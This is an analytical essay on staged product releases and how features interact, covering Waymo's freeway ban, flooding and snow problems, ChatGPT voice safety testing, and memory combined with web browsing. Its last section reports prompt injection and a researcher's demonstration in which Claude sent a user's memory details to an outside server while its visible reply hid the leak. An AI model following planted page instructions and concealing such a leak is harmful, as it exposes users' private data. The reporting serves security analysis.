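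Withdrawing freeways can also shift risk to city streets, because a regulator that withdraws one driving condition increases the use of another. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that some Los Angeles riders may now face longer trips because their usual route included a freeway. Those who still take a Waymo will pass through more junctions and meet more pedestrians. Waymo's street record suggests that the added risk is small, and it is probably worth accepting to keep the cars away from road crews.

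### What the freeway approval covered

Freeway driving was easy to withdraw, partly because there is little doubt about which roads a freeway ban covers. In May, Waymo's committee acted the day after seven cars entered the roadworks. In November, the DMV's order took effect within a week of the incidents, and the street service continued. Potter reports that Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, which lets it collect evidence while the restriction lasts. Cruise's suspension in 2023 was much broader, because no driving condition separated the dangerous behaviour from the rest of its service.

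The approval was less successful at describing what Waymo's cars could do. Waymo's filed ODD includes freeways as a type of road, with no conditional limits, so it covers clear roads as well as ramps closed overnight, coned-off lanes and traffic breaks, in which police hold back traffic. Employee rides and millions of miles of driving gave Waymo good evidence about ordinary conditions, which make up nearly all freeway driving, but only weak evidence about closures and traffic breaks, which cars rarely encounter.

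According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, Waymo must show that its cars can recognise and safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations" within their operational design domain before the DMV will let them back on freeways. The department will review Waymo's corrections and can keep the restriction if it finds that they fall short. Potter notes that the DMV has given no timeline.

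These terms are more demanding than a mileage total because they describe situations instead of road types, but they are also less exact. A company could stage closures on a test track and count how often its cars enter them, but the public terms set no passing threshold, and "other roadway situations" could include almost anything.

From the start, Waymo could have limited freeway trips to routes without scheduled closures. With a complete schedule, that limit would have kept its cars out of the planned roadwork in Phoenix. It would not have helped on Interstate 280, because police start a traffic break in response to a problem that has just occurred on the road ahead, so the break can't be scheduled.

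## Waymo in new cities: rain, flooded roads and snow

Opening a new city exposes a service to many new conditions at once, including the climate, storm drains, traffic laws and school traffic, whereas opening freeways adds one type of road. Waymo opens each city in stages, but the stages mainly control who may ride. Streets can flood and traffic lights can fail at any stage, and such conditions caused much of Waymo's problems outside the freeways.

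### From mapping to public rides

Waymo has followed its usual order of steps in Denver. *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon."* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the company began testing and collecting 3D data on the streets there in September 2025. At first, trained specialists sat behind the wheel. On July 8, 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon drive without them in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas, initially only for employees. By late August, its cars had been carrying staff around Denver for more than a month.

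Waymo then opened to public riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on September 1, according to Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026). Rides were by invitation only. *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026) describes a fleet of "dozens" of cars covering 60 square miles, which is most of the city but not the airport.

San Antonio went through the same stages earlier. In late 2025, Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* announced driverless operation there and in four other cities. The first invited riders began using the service on February 24, 2026, and KSAT (2026), a local television station, reported that the cars would stay off highways and interstates.

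| City | Driverless operation announced | First invited riders | Open to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | Late 2025 | February 24, 2026 | October 14, 2026 |
| Denver | July 8, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | No date given at launch |
| San Diego | July 8, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | No date given at launch |
| Tampa | July 8, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | No date given at launch |

The invited stage can include enough riders to provide a lot of evidence about ordinary days. Dallas and Houston opened to invited riders on the same day as San Antonio, and by the time they opened to everyone in August, Waymo had carried nearly 150,000 people in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston. The stage before invited rides is much shorter. In Denver, less than eight weeks, all in summer, passed between the July announcement and the first public rides.

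Waymo can move this quickly because it treats most of its evidence from one city as valid in others. It describes its driving system as "generalizable" and uses the same software and operating methods everywhere. *Safe, Routine, Ready* says that in each new city Waymo compares the system's performance with a "proven baseline", looks for unusual local characteristics and adjusts the software where necessary. It also says that fewer of these adjustments are needed with each new city.

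Much of this is plausible, since cyclists look alike in Tampa and San Diego, and a correction Waymo makes because of one city reaches the others in the next software release. But the post doesn't give the baseline or list the local characteristics, and the comparison can only cover what happens during the test period. Denver's test winter was warm and dry, according to Denver7's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*. Waymo told the station that data from snowier cities would prepare the whole fleet for harsher conditions. Denver's own year of testing therefore contributed rather little on snow.

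### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the children have crossed. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to stay stopped. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and then heard from the Austin school district, which had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's lawyer, who wrote that five of these cases came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo reassured the district about software updates.

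Waymo recalled the software in December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again before it had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. The fault was therefore not simply a failure to notice buses.

Education Week (2026) reported in January that violations in Austin had continued after the recall, despite the new software, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, is looking into an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, and similar incidents there. The NTSB says the recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system.

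The recall covered that whole generation of the system, so the defect was not limited to Austin. Waymo's cars met school buses often there, and video cameras on the buses recorded the encounters. A city without such cameras could have the same problem and a much lower count. It is also impossible to tell from the 19 cases whether Waymo did worse in Austin than elsewhere without knowing how many school buses its cars met in each place.

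Austin's school district asked Waymo more than once to keep its cars off the roads while school buses were running each morning and afternoon. This limit would be conditional, since the cars could still drive at those hours during school holidays. It would be easy to check because school calendars and bus timetables are public and precise. However, Waymo would lose service during two busy parts of the school day.

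### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo had served San Francisco for years when a power cut on a Saturday in December 2025 darkened nearly a third of the city. Its software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. However, so many requests arrived at once that they piled up, and some cars waited long enough to worsen the congestion. Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

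Such a backlog can form quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. If 600 cars each request help once every four hours, staff receive 150 requests an hour. If they can answer 400 an hour, no car waits long. But if a power cut makes each car request help once an hour, 600 requests arrive and the queue grows by 200 an hour. After half an hour, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait at its junction for about 15 minutes.

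A test at a single dark junction would not reveal this delay, because a single car requesting confirmation gets a quick answer. The delay depends on how many other junctions are dark and how many cars Waymo has in the city. Waymo wrote that it had set up the confirmation checks during its early deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to its current scale. A procedure that works when a company tests it can therefore be inadequate two years later because the fleet has grown, even if the software and streets haven't changed. The CPUC chose not to limit fleet size in Cruise's 2022 permit.

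Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests for human confirmation, but it also removes some of the checking that Waymo had added out of caution. The benefit therefore depends on how well the cars judge these junctions on their own.

### When rain meets a low road

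Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026), which announced the February openings in San Antonio and three other cities, stated that the technology could handle conditions from bright sun to "sudden downpours". Eight weeks later, on April 20, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the recall report Waymo later filed with NHTSA, the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going.

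Floodwater from Salado Creek swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to the Florida radio station WDBO, which relied on reporting by the *San Antonio Express-News*. Nobody was hurt.

The car had detected the water but did not respond correctly. The recall report limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", but these included an ordinary city road with a 40 mph limit, so keeping the San Antonio service off highways did not prevent the failure.

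Waymo responded the same day with weather-related controls and map changes that excluded more of the situations in which a car might encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. On April 24, its Safety Board decided on a recall of 3,791 vehicles. The controls and map changes were only an interim remedy, and NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final one.

The interim remedy is a conditional limit, under which the weather determines whether a car may use a particular road. Waymo's California ODD, by contrast, allows all rain on all types of road. That document did not govern a trip in Texas, but it shows that an approval for "all rain" leaves open whether a car can safely use a flooded road. Water can carry a car away if it is deep or fast enough, which depends on the shape of the ground and the drains as well as the rain.

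Water collects at a low point when it runs in faster than the drains can take it away. The depth then rises at a rate of

(r × C − D) / A

where r is the rainfall, C is the area that drains towards the low point, D is the volume the drains remove per hour and A is the area of the low point itself. Take an invented underpass of 500 square metres that receives the runoff from 20,000 square metres of paving, with drains that remove 600 cubic metres an hour. Rain at 30 millimetres an hour delivers exactly 600 cubic metres, so the underpass stays clear. At 50 millimetres it delivers 1,000, and the remaining 400 raise the water by 80 centimetres an hour. The underpass is 40 centimetres deep after half an hour, and about 30 centimetres of fast-moving water can carry away a small car.

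Both rates count as heavy rain under the ASAM concept paper's definition, which starts at 5 millimetres an hour, so a company could drive through a lot of "heavy rain" without encountering a flooded road. Rainfall alone also doesn't identify which roads are dangerous. If leaves block half the drain, 30 millimetres an hour is enough to raise the water by 60 centimetres an hour, while a street at the top of a hill may stay passable throughout the storm.

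A creek can rise because of rain several miles upstream, and water can stay on a road after the rain has stopped. A car that checks only for rain at its own location could therefore encounter a flooded road in dry weather. Flood warnings are a better guide. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect around San Antonio on April 20 and describes water rising rapidly in low-lying areas. A rule that closed low-lying, high-speed roads during such warnings might have kept the car away from the creek, if the warning came before the car reached the road.

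Flooding may be the clearest example of the interaction formula on the roads. A low road is harmless in dry weather, and heavy rain on a well-drained road adds a modest risk, so nearly all the danger comes from the combination. The San Antonio defect also required a faster road, so Waymo could have tested in rain on low streets with a 25 mph limit, seen its cars stop correctly at the water, and still missed the fault.

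### Six cities in May

A month after Waymo applied the interim remedy, storms in the South showed that it was incomplete. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that footage from Atlanta showed a Waymo car standing in water almost up to its headlights. Either the car was on a slow street and the recall had described only part of the problem, or it was on a faster one that the new limits had failed to keep it off.

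Waymo then suspended all service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, according to Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. The company said it was responding to recent incidents and forecasts of more heavy rain. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, which counts one city fewer, adds that Waymo was still working on its software for flooded roads and would consider the weather and road conditions before resuming.

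These halts weaken the claim that local differences are shrinking with every city. They also show how shared software links the risks in different cities. The six cities have different streets and drains, but Waymo's system had the same weakness in all of them, and a single band of storms could threaten several at once. Opening one city at a time is meant to keep mistakes small, but some of that protection is lost when the same fault can halt service in six cities.

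### Snow and Denver's first winter

Waymo's California ODD still excludes widespread snow or ice. In July 2025, Waymo told *The Boston Globe* that it had not yet validated its system for driverless operation in snow (The Denver Gazette, 2025).

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) explains how the company planned to operate in snow. The post describes snow as a range of conditions. Snowfall may be anything from a few flakes to a whiteout, the road may have slush, ice or clear tyre tracks, and ploughed snow may narrow the street. Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and when a car detects less grip, it adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking. Each car also shares the weather information it gathers with the rest of the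 fleet in its city.

Tens of thousands of miles of driving in snow are useful for learning what snow looks like but far too few to measure a crash rate. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over 270 million miles than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841. That implies human drivers would have had about 1,026, or 3.8 per million miles. Over 50,000 miles, they would be expected to have 0.19 such crashes. Even if snow made crashes five times as likely, the expected number would be about one, so a snow record with no injuries would hardly distinguish a good system from a mediocre one.

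Waymo therefore also uses closed test courses, where it can make a car lose traction on ice, and simulation, which covers rare events such as the snowfall in New Orleans in early 2025. This is a sensible way to study dangerous or rare situations, but the simulation results depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces tyres on ice, and the post gives no figures for that. Waymo also promises "clear guidelines" on when the cars will operate in local conditions, but the post does not set them out.

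Those guidelines will matter first in Denver. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* reports that the city averages about 56 inches of snow a year, compared with under five in Nashville, previously the coldest city in Waymo's service. The Ojai, the vehicle Waymo uses in Denver, has improved equipment for cleaning its sensors in snow. This addresses visibility, but not stopping on ice. When the service opened in September, Waymo did not say whether the cars would drive in snow, and there seem to have been no news reports of them carrying passengers in it by early December.

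TNW also reports Waymo's explanation that its cars come to a safe stop when conditions deteriorate, like a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass. This works for one car in a brief squall. If a snowstorm stops dozens of cars within the same half hour, they may block streets that ploughs and ambulances need, much as waiting cars blocked streets during San Francisco's power cut. An overpass may be good shelter from snow, but the road beneath it is often low and may flood in heavy rain.

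European law would leave Waymo less discretion. TNW reports that the European Union treats weather limits as part of the operational design domain that a regulator approves, and requires the car to perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre when it reaches the edge of that domain. Waymo plans to start a service in Munich in late 2027, so it will have to put its winter limits in writing there. A written limit can still describe the wrong conditions, as "all rain" shows, but riders and officials can at least compare it with what the cars do.

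### Pausing before a storm

Weather is useful as a step in a staged release because a company can often see bad weather coming and take its cars off the road first. Two pauses in San Francisco in November 2026 show why acting early matters. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on November 18 during heavy rain and local flooding. By then, several of its cars had been unable to get through flooded streets and had caused traffic jams, as Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports.

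Waymo's next pause began before the bad weather arrived. On Sunday, November 22, Waymo announced that it would stop service at 4 a.m. the next day because of a forecast atmospheric river (a long band of very moist air) and king tides (the highest tides of the year). ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) notes that the tides were due to peak on Tuesday and Wednesday, so Waymo acted at least a day ahead. Where storm drains empty into the bay, high tides worsen street flooding by slowing the outflow (D in the formula above). The city had already asked people to avoid nonessential travel, so the lost rides probably mattered less than in a normal week.

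Power cuts and police traffic breaks come with no comparable warning. Flash floods fall in between. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that at Christmas 2025, Waymo paused service in the city only after an early-morning flash flood warning. Such a warning can leave enough time to stop accepting new riders but not to return every car to its depot.

A citywide pause cancels trips along dry hilltops as well as through underpasses. Closing only the roads likely to flood, as Waymo tried to do in April, would keep more of the service running, but it works only if the map includes every such road and someone knows which drains are blocked. After Atlanta, a citywide pause looks safer until Waymo has a final remedy that it has tested in floods.

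Cars also gather no evidence about storms while they wait in their depots, so with frequent pauses the fleet's mileage can grow for years while its record in severe weather stays thin. The public map doesn't show this gap either. Software can enforce the exact boundary of Denver's 60 square miles, but the streets inside it are warm and dry in September and may be icy in January. Waymo could treat winter in Denver as a separate step and put specialists back behind the wheel for the first snowfalls. The cars would then collect the local evidence they couldn't get last winter, which was dry, with someone on board to take over.

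## Voice in ChatGPT

Voice seems to be the AI feature most like a driving condition. It adds a way of talking to the assistant, much as a freeway adds a type of road, and users always know whether it is on. ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, has offered voice since before 2024, but the underlying product has changed several times. In early 2026 it could do much less than the text version, but by that autumn it could direct the work of other AI models.

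### The 2024 rollout

The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). One turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. GPT-4o, released in 2024, handled text, images and sound in a single neural network and answered speech in about a third of a second on average.

OpenAI released GPT-4o with text output first, then opened Advanced Voice Mode, which let the model speak, to a limited group in summer 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes how OpenAI prepared. Between March and June, more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried to make the model misbehave. In the last of four phases, they used the voice mode in the iPhone app, as customers would.

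Some of the risks came from the new design. In the chained system, the language model received only a transcript, so it had no voice to copy or recognise. GPT-4o received the user's audio directly, and in rare cases during testing it unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI trained it to use only preset voices recorded with actors, and added a separate classifier that checks the output and cuts it off if the voice changes. The classifier caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's internal tests, though it also stopped some conversations needlessly.

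A model that processes speech might identify a stranger from a recording. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse such requests, which raised its rate of correct refusals from 83% to 98%. When asked about a speaker's traits, the model should refuse to judge their intelligence from their voice and should hedge about their accent. It handled these requests correctly 84% of the time, up from 60%.

OpenAI also tested whether its text safety training still worked in speech. It converted its existing text safety prompts into audio with a speech generator, played them to GPT-4o and graded transcripts of the answers. The model avoided disallowed content on 95% of the text prompts and 93% of the spoken ones, and it refused harmless requests about equally often in both. Most of the training had carried over, but the failure rate was two-fifths higher in speech, at 7% compared with 5% in text.

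The synthetic speech was cleaner than real speech often is. OpenAI acknowledged that the test might not capture background noise, intonation or people talking over each other, and it had anecdotal evidence that noise, echoes and interruptions made the model's safety behaviour less reliable. The 93% result therefore applies to good conditions, much like a driving record from freeways without roadworks.

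### A trial of text and two voices

OpenAI's 2024 tests graded what the model said, but not how months of talking to it might affect people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI studied the effects of use over 28 days. They asked participants to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day, though some averaged less. The study enrolled 2,539 US adults and analysed the 981 who completed it.

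The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. A personal prompt might be a request for help reflecting on what the participant was grateful for, and a non-personal one might be a question about how historical events shaped modern technology.

This crossed design pairs every mode with every kind of conversation, making nine groups. It can therefore provide the fourth rate in the interaction formula, the one Waymo lacked for freeway roadworks. In this study, that rate is the average outcome, such as emotional dependence on the chatbot, among people who had personal conversations by voice.

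The table gives the main results. The two voice columns compare people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, and the last column shows the difference associated with one standard deviation more daily use.

| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice against text | Engaging voice against text | More daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0–5) | No significant difference reported | +0.03, not significant | −0.05 |
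| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

Voice did slightly better than text, but the largest effect was only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Dependence was low to begin with, averaging 1.45 after the first week, so we can learn little from the trial about the few people who become seriously attached.

Comparing people with equal usage also leaves out any harm that voice might do by getting people to use ChatGPT for longer. People with the engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 for people using text. It is uncertain whether longer use causes harm, because participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, and lonelier people may have used it more.

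The same problem affects the interactions that Fang and colleagues did find, because each combines a condition the researchers assigned with an amount of use that participants chose. Voice lost its advantage as daily use rose. Heavier use was associated with less socialising and more problematic use with the neutral voice than with text. It was also associated with more dependence in non-personal conversations than in open-ended ones.

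None of the interaction terms the paper describes combines mode with kind of conversation, the only pair of factors that the researchers assigned themselves. The trial could have estimated that interaction only roughly. Each group had about 109 people. A comparison of one voice with text can pool three groups on each side, but the interaction estimate uses four single groups, so its variance is six times as large. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the voice comparison would have required about six times as many participants.

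Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier or less lonely overall. The instructions that made a voice "engaging" also changed what it said, so it is hard to attribute any effect to the sound alone. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, whereas some ChatGPT plans now allow three hours of voice a day or more.

### What memory might add

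Memory could make a spoken relationship feel more continuous. OpenAI raised this possibility in 2024, warning that a model that completes tasks while "remembering" key details could encourage over-reliance and dependence. It reported no measurements, and Fang and colleagues did not vary memory. No published study appears to separate the effects of memory and voice, so nobody knows how strongly they interact.

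It is hard to guess whether memory has a larger effect in voice or in text. In the trial, people disclosed more about themselves when typing than when speaking, perhaps because typing is more private. Memory might therefore have more personal information to draw on in text. A study with four groups, voice and text each with memory on and off, would be a straightforward test.

OpenAI tests for what it calls emotional reliance by checking that the model avoids content its policies forbid on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The score therefore measures the model's replies, not the user's state of mind. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports two such tests of GPT-Live-1, the voice model that replaced Advanced Voice Mode in July 2026. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.91 on artificial prompts, compared with 0.72 for its predecessor, and 0.82 on prompts from real users, compared with 0.88.

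The drop was not statistically significant, but it deserves attention because OpenAI built the real-user test around cases that the old model had handled poorly, which should have favoured the new one. The real prompts also often came with longer histories and more persistent users, where attachment is most likely to matter. OpenAI has promised to monitor emotional reliance over the longer term after launch.

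### An older model behind the voice

In November 2025, OpenAI moved voice from its own screen into the ordinary chat window, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Voice Mode Now Works Inside Your Existing Conversation* (2025). Voice and text chat now looked like one product, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s voice mode just got a major upgrade* noted that voice still used a different model.

The gap widened as the text models improved. In *ChatGPT voice mode is a weaker model*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out in April that voice mode used a model from the GPT-4o era, although people expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest one. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, it answered April 2024. Willison also quoted the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who observed that voice mode would "fumble the dumbest questions" while OpenAI's best coding product spent an hour restructuring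 a whole code base.

Running voice on a separate, weaker model limits its interaction with other features. When OpenAI gives its text model a new ability, the voice model doesn't get it, so the safety record of voice changes less. The separation was only partial, since the older voice mode could already search the web and use memory. But a model that struggles with simple questions is unlikely to carry out a long and dangerous task.

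That separation made voice less useful to users. Willison (2026) wrote in July that he had mostly stopped using it because the model was too old and weak to be a good brainstorming partner. A company can keep a feature separate by holding it back in this way, but customers and competitors will press it to stop.

### Tools and agents by voice

GPT-Live, launched on July 8, 2026, kept a separate voice model but removed most of the limits that came with it. The new model can listen and speak at the same time. When a question needs a web search or harder reasoning, it passes the work to a stronger model in the background and keeps talking until the result comes back.

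Thurrott, a technology news site, reported that GPT-Live did not initially support connected apps or plugins, which link ChatGPT to services such as email and calendars. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, voice gained both on September 23, eleven weeks after the launch. It also came to ChatGPT Work, where users can ask aloud for a spreadsheet or a task in a web browser.

| Version | What produced the answers | What a spoken request could reach |
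|---|---|---|
| Original voice | A language model between two speech models | Text replies, read aloud |
| Advanced Voice Mode, from 2024 | One GPT-4o-era model | Search and memory by mid-2026 |
| GPT-Live, July 2026 | A voice model, with GPT-5.5 for harder work | Search, memory, images and files |
| GPT-Live, late September 2026 | A voice model, with GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder work | Also connected apps, documents and a browser |

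Users can also direct agents by voice. Agents are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser. In the desktop app, users can start tasks, check on them and coordinate several agents through one spoken conversation, according to OpenAI's help page. Outside developers can connect the voice model to a text model of their choice, including another company's, or to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

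The voice model mostly uses tools by delegating the work to another model. OpenAI relied on this division in its July safety review. It judged that the voice models could not plausibly reach its "High" risk level without delegation, and that delegated work would have the safeguards of the model doing it. OpenAI also ran its harmful-content tests with delegation switched on, so those results cover the combined system as it stood in July.

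Two models that are each safe can still cause errors when one passes a request to the other. If the voice model interprets "don't send it" as "send it", the model behind it may carry out the wrong instruction exactly as given. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the voice model misunderstands one request in 100 and that one request in 20 asks for something the user can't undo. Voice and tools together would then cause one irreversible error in every 2,000 requests. That risk comes entirely from combining the two features, because typed requests avoid the mishearing and a voice product without tools can't take the action.

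Speech from a television or another person in the room could cause the same kind of mistake. According to OpenAI's help page, existing permissions and restrictions on actions still apply in voice, so the model will ask for confirmation before acting on some of these errors. That protects users if they check what the model is about to do, which is harder while walking the dog than while looking at a screen.

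### How clean a step voice is

"Voice" describes what OpenAI has released about as loosely as "freeways" did for Waymo. Although it is clear whether a user is speaking to ChatGPT, the word covers every row of the table above, from a reply read aloud to a browser session that the user never sees.

Voice is easy to switch off. Parents can block it for their teenagers, and the system can end a spoken conversation that becomes dangerous. Fang and colleagues disabled voice for their text groups, but for technical reasons they could not disable text for their voice groups. After a call ends, an unfinished task in ChatGPT Work can continue in text.

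Voice meets the test of interaction less well than it did in April, and it has never stayed the same for long. OpenAI replaced the model behind GPT-Live within about two months, so the July scores apply to a combination of models that many users no longer have. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a newer system card for GPT-Live-1.1, the voice model released in October, but OpenAI can change the models that do the delegated work without changing the voice model.

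In July, OpenAI committed to reassessing its cybersecurity safeguards before enabling more tools for the voice models. Adding tools is a better reason for review than adding a new voice or making conversation smoother, because the added risk comes mainly from what the model can access through a spoken request. But OpenAI's commitment is self-imposed, unlike the new approvals that California requires for driving.

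## Memory and web browsing in the same assistant

Memory's interaction with web browsing is well documented, although nobody has measured its interaction with voice. In July 2026, a security researcher showed that Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, could leak personal details from its memory to an outside website. Claude needed browsing to send the details out, and without memory it would have had few to send.

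### How the two features arrived

OpenAI first offered browsing in March 2023, to a small group from a waiting list. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), staff and outside testers had tried to misuse browsing and other add-ons. They found that add-ons without safeguards were open to prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text planted in a web page, file or message as an instruction. OpenAI limited the browser to retrieving pages, so it could not submit forms. The company wrote that this reduced some risks but did not eliminate them.

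All subscribers to the paid Plus plan could try browsing from May. On July 3, OpenAI withdrew the feature because ChatGPT sometimes displayed the full text of a web page when a user asked for it, which could get around a publisher's paywall. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall flaw* quotes the company as saying, "This is why we started with a beta". Browsing returned 86 days later. Websites could now control how ChatGPT accessed them, according to CMSWire's *OpenAI Enables ChatGPT Bing Web Browser Plugin After 3 Dark Months*.

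The staged release worked well here. OpenAI found a fault, withdrew one feature and kept the rest of ChatGPT running. But the fault was in browsing alone, and any subscriber could trigger it. The beta could not have revealed a problem that also required memory, because ChatGPT didn't have memory yet.

OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024, four months after browsing left beta. Willison (2024) explained that the model could save notes about the user, which ChatGPT then added to the model's input in later conversations. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the test's purpose as "to learn how useful it is". In response to feedback, the company began notifying users whenever ChatGPT updated its memories. The announcement also discusses bias and sensitive information, such as health details, but not browsing.

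Claude also gained web browsing before memory. Anthropic's *Claude can now search the web* (2025) announced web search in March 2025, and by May Claude could also open any link that a user pasted into a chat (Willison, 2025). Anthropic's *Release notes* list memory as arriving in September.

| Step | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| First web access | March 2023, from a waiting list | March 2025 |
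| Wider web access | October 2023, out of beta | May 2025, all plans worldwide |
| First memory | February 2024, small test | September 2025, workplace plans |
| Memory for all free users | September 2024 | March 2026 |
| Later change to memory | April 2025, draws on all past chats | July 2026, separate entries that Claude updates during a chat |

Anthropic first released memory to workplaces and promised further testing before offering it more widely, according to its *Bringing memory to teams at work*. Individual subscribers received it in October. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) reports that the company had checked whether memory would reinforce harmful patterns, make Claude too accommodating or lead to attempts to bypass its safeguards. Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade* adds that Anthropic adjusted how memory worked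 in response to the tests.

These were sensible tests of how memory might change Claude's replies. Neither article mentions a test of what a hostile website could extract from an assistant with both memory and web access.

### The lethal trifecta

Three months before Claude gained memory, Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data from an AI system that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Willison called this combination the lethal trifecta. Such systems are vulnerable because language models follow instructions in the text they read and cannot reliably tell whether those instructions came from the user or from a stranger. Willison listed 17 cases since April 2023, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others.

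The table applies this to memory and browsing.

| Features in use | Private data | Untrusted content | A way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Only from the current chat | Only if the user supplies it | No |
| Memory | Yes, from past chats | Only if the user supplies it | No |
| Browsing | Only from the current chat | Yes | Possibly |
| Both | Yes, from past chats | Yes | Possibly |

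Browsing exposes the model to untrusted content because anyone can publish a web page. It may also let information out, since opening a page sends whoever runs the site a request, which can contain data. Whether it does depends on which addresses the model may open.

Memory gives an assistant a store of private data, while web browsing can expose it to hostile text and gives it a way to send data out. Adding the second feature, whichever it is, combines all three. ChatGPT and Claude both added memory second. Memory seems the safer of the two features because it doesn't contact anyone outside the company, and someone reviewing it alone would find only the private data. Memory would have been less of a concern in an assistant that couldn't browse.

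A feature's name can also hide when the set becomes complete. In August 2025, Anthropic let some paying customers use Claude to search their past chats, a month before it launched any feature called memory. That search tool already gave Claude access to private information from earlier conversations.

Browsing without memory still carries some risk. A user might paste a confidential contract into a chat and then ask for web research on the other company, which would combine all three properties. But an attacker could reach only that conversation, whereas memory may expose details from months of conversations.

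### The leak from Claude's memory

Anthropic had a safeguard against this kind of theft. Its developer guide, *Web fetch tool*, explains that Claude could open only web addresses that the user had provided or that had appeared in earlier search results or fetched pages, not addresses it had constructed itself. Software outside the model enforced the rule, so instructions on a hostile page could not override it. Willison (2025) tested the consumer app in September 2025, found the same restriction and concluded that nobody could use the tool to steal data.

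Ten months later, Ayush Paul found a gap in the rule, which blocked the obvious route for leaking data but still allowed addresses that could carry some information out. Paul (2026), in *The Memory Heist*, considered Claude's memory system secure in itself and asked what would happen when it was paired with web browsing. In a demonstration on Paul's own account, Claude sent Paul's name, employer and hometown to an outside server, and its visible reply did not reveal the leak.

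According to Willison (2026), Anthropic then narrowed the rule so that Claude's web-fetching tool could no longer follow links found in fetched pages. Baba Aissa (2026) also reported the fix in *« Les gens leur confient tout », on décortique la faille qui faisait fuiter*. Willison adds that Anthropic paid Paul no reward, saying it had already identified the problem internally. If so, Anthropic knew of the gap before closing it, though Willison does not say for how long.

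When Paul published the finding, workplace customers had had memory for ten months and free users for four. The gradual release gave Anthropic time to watch how people used memory before millions more received it. But the gap remained open through every stage because ordinary use would not have exposed it.

### Why the risks do not add

The number of successful thefts per million conversations can be written as

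H × f × D × E

H is the number of conversations in which the model reads a hostile page, and f is the share of those in which it follows the page's instructions. D is the share in which it has private data worth stealing, and E is the share in which it can send the data out.

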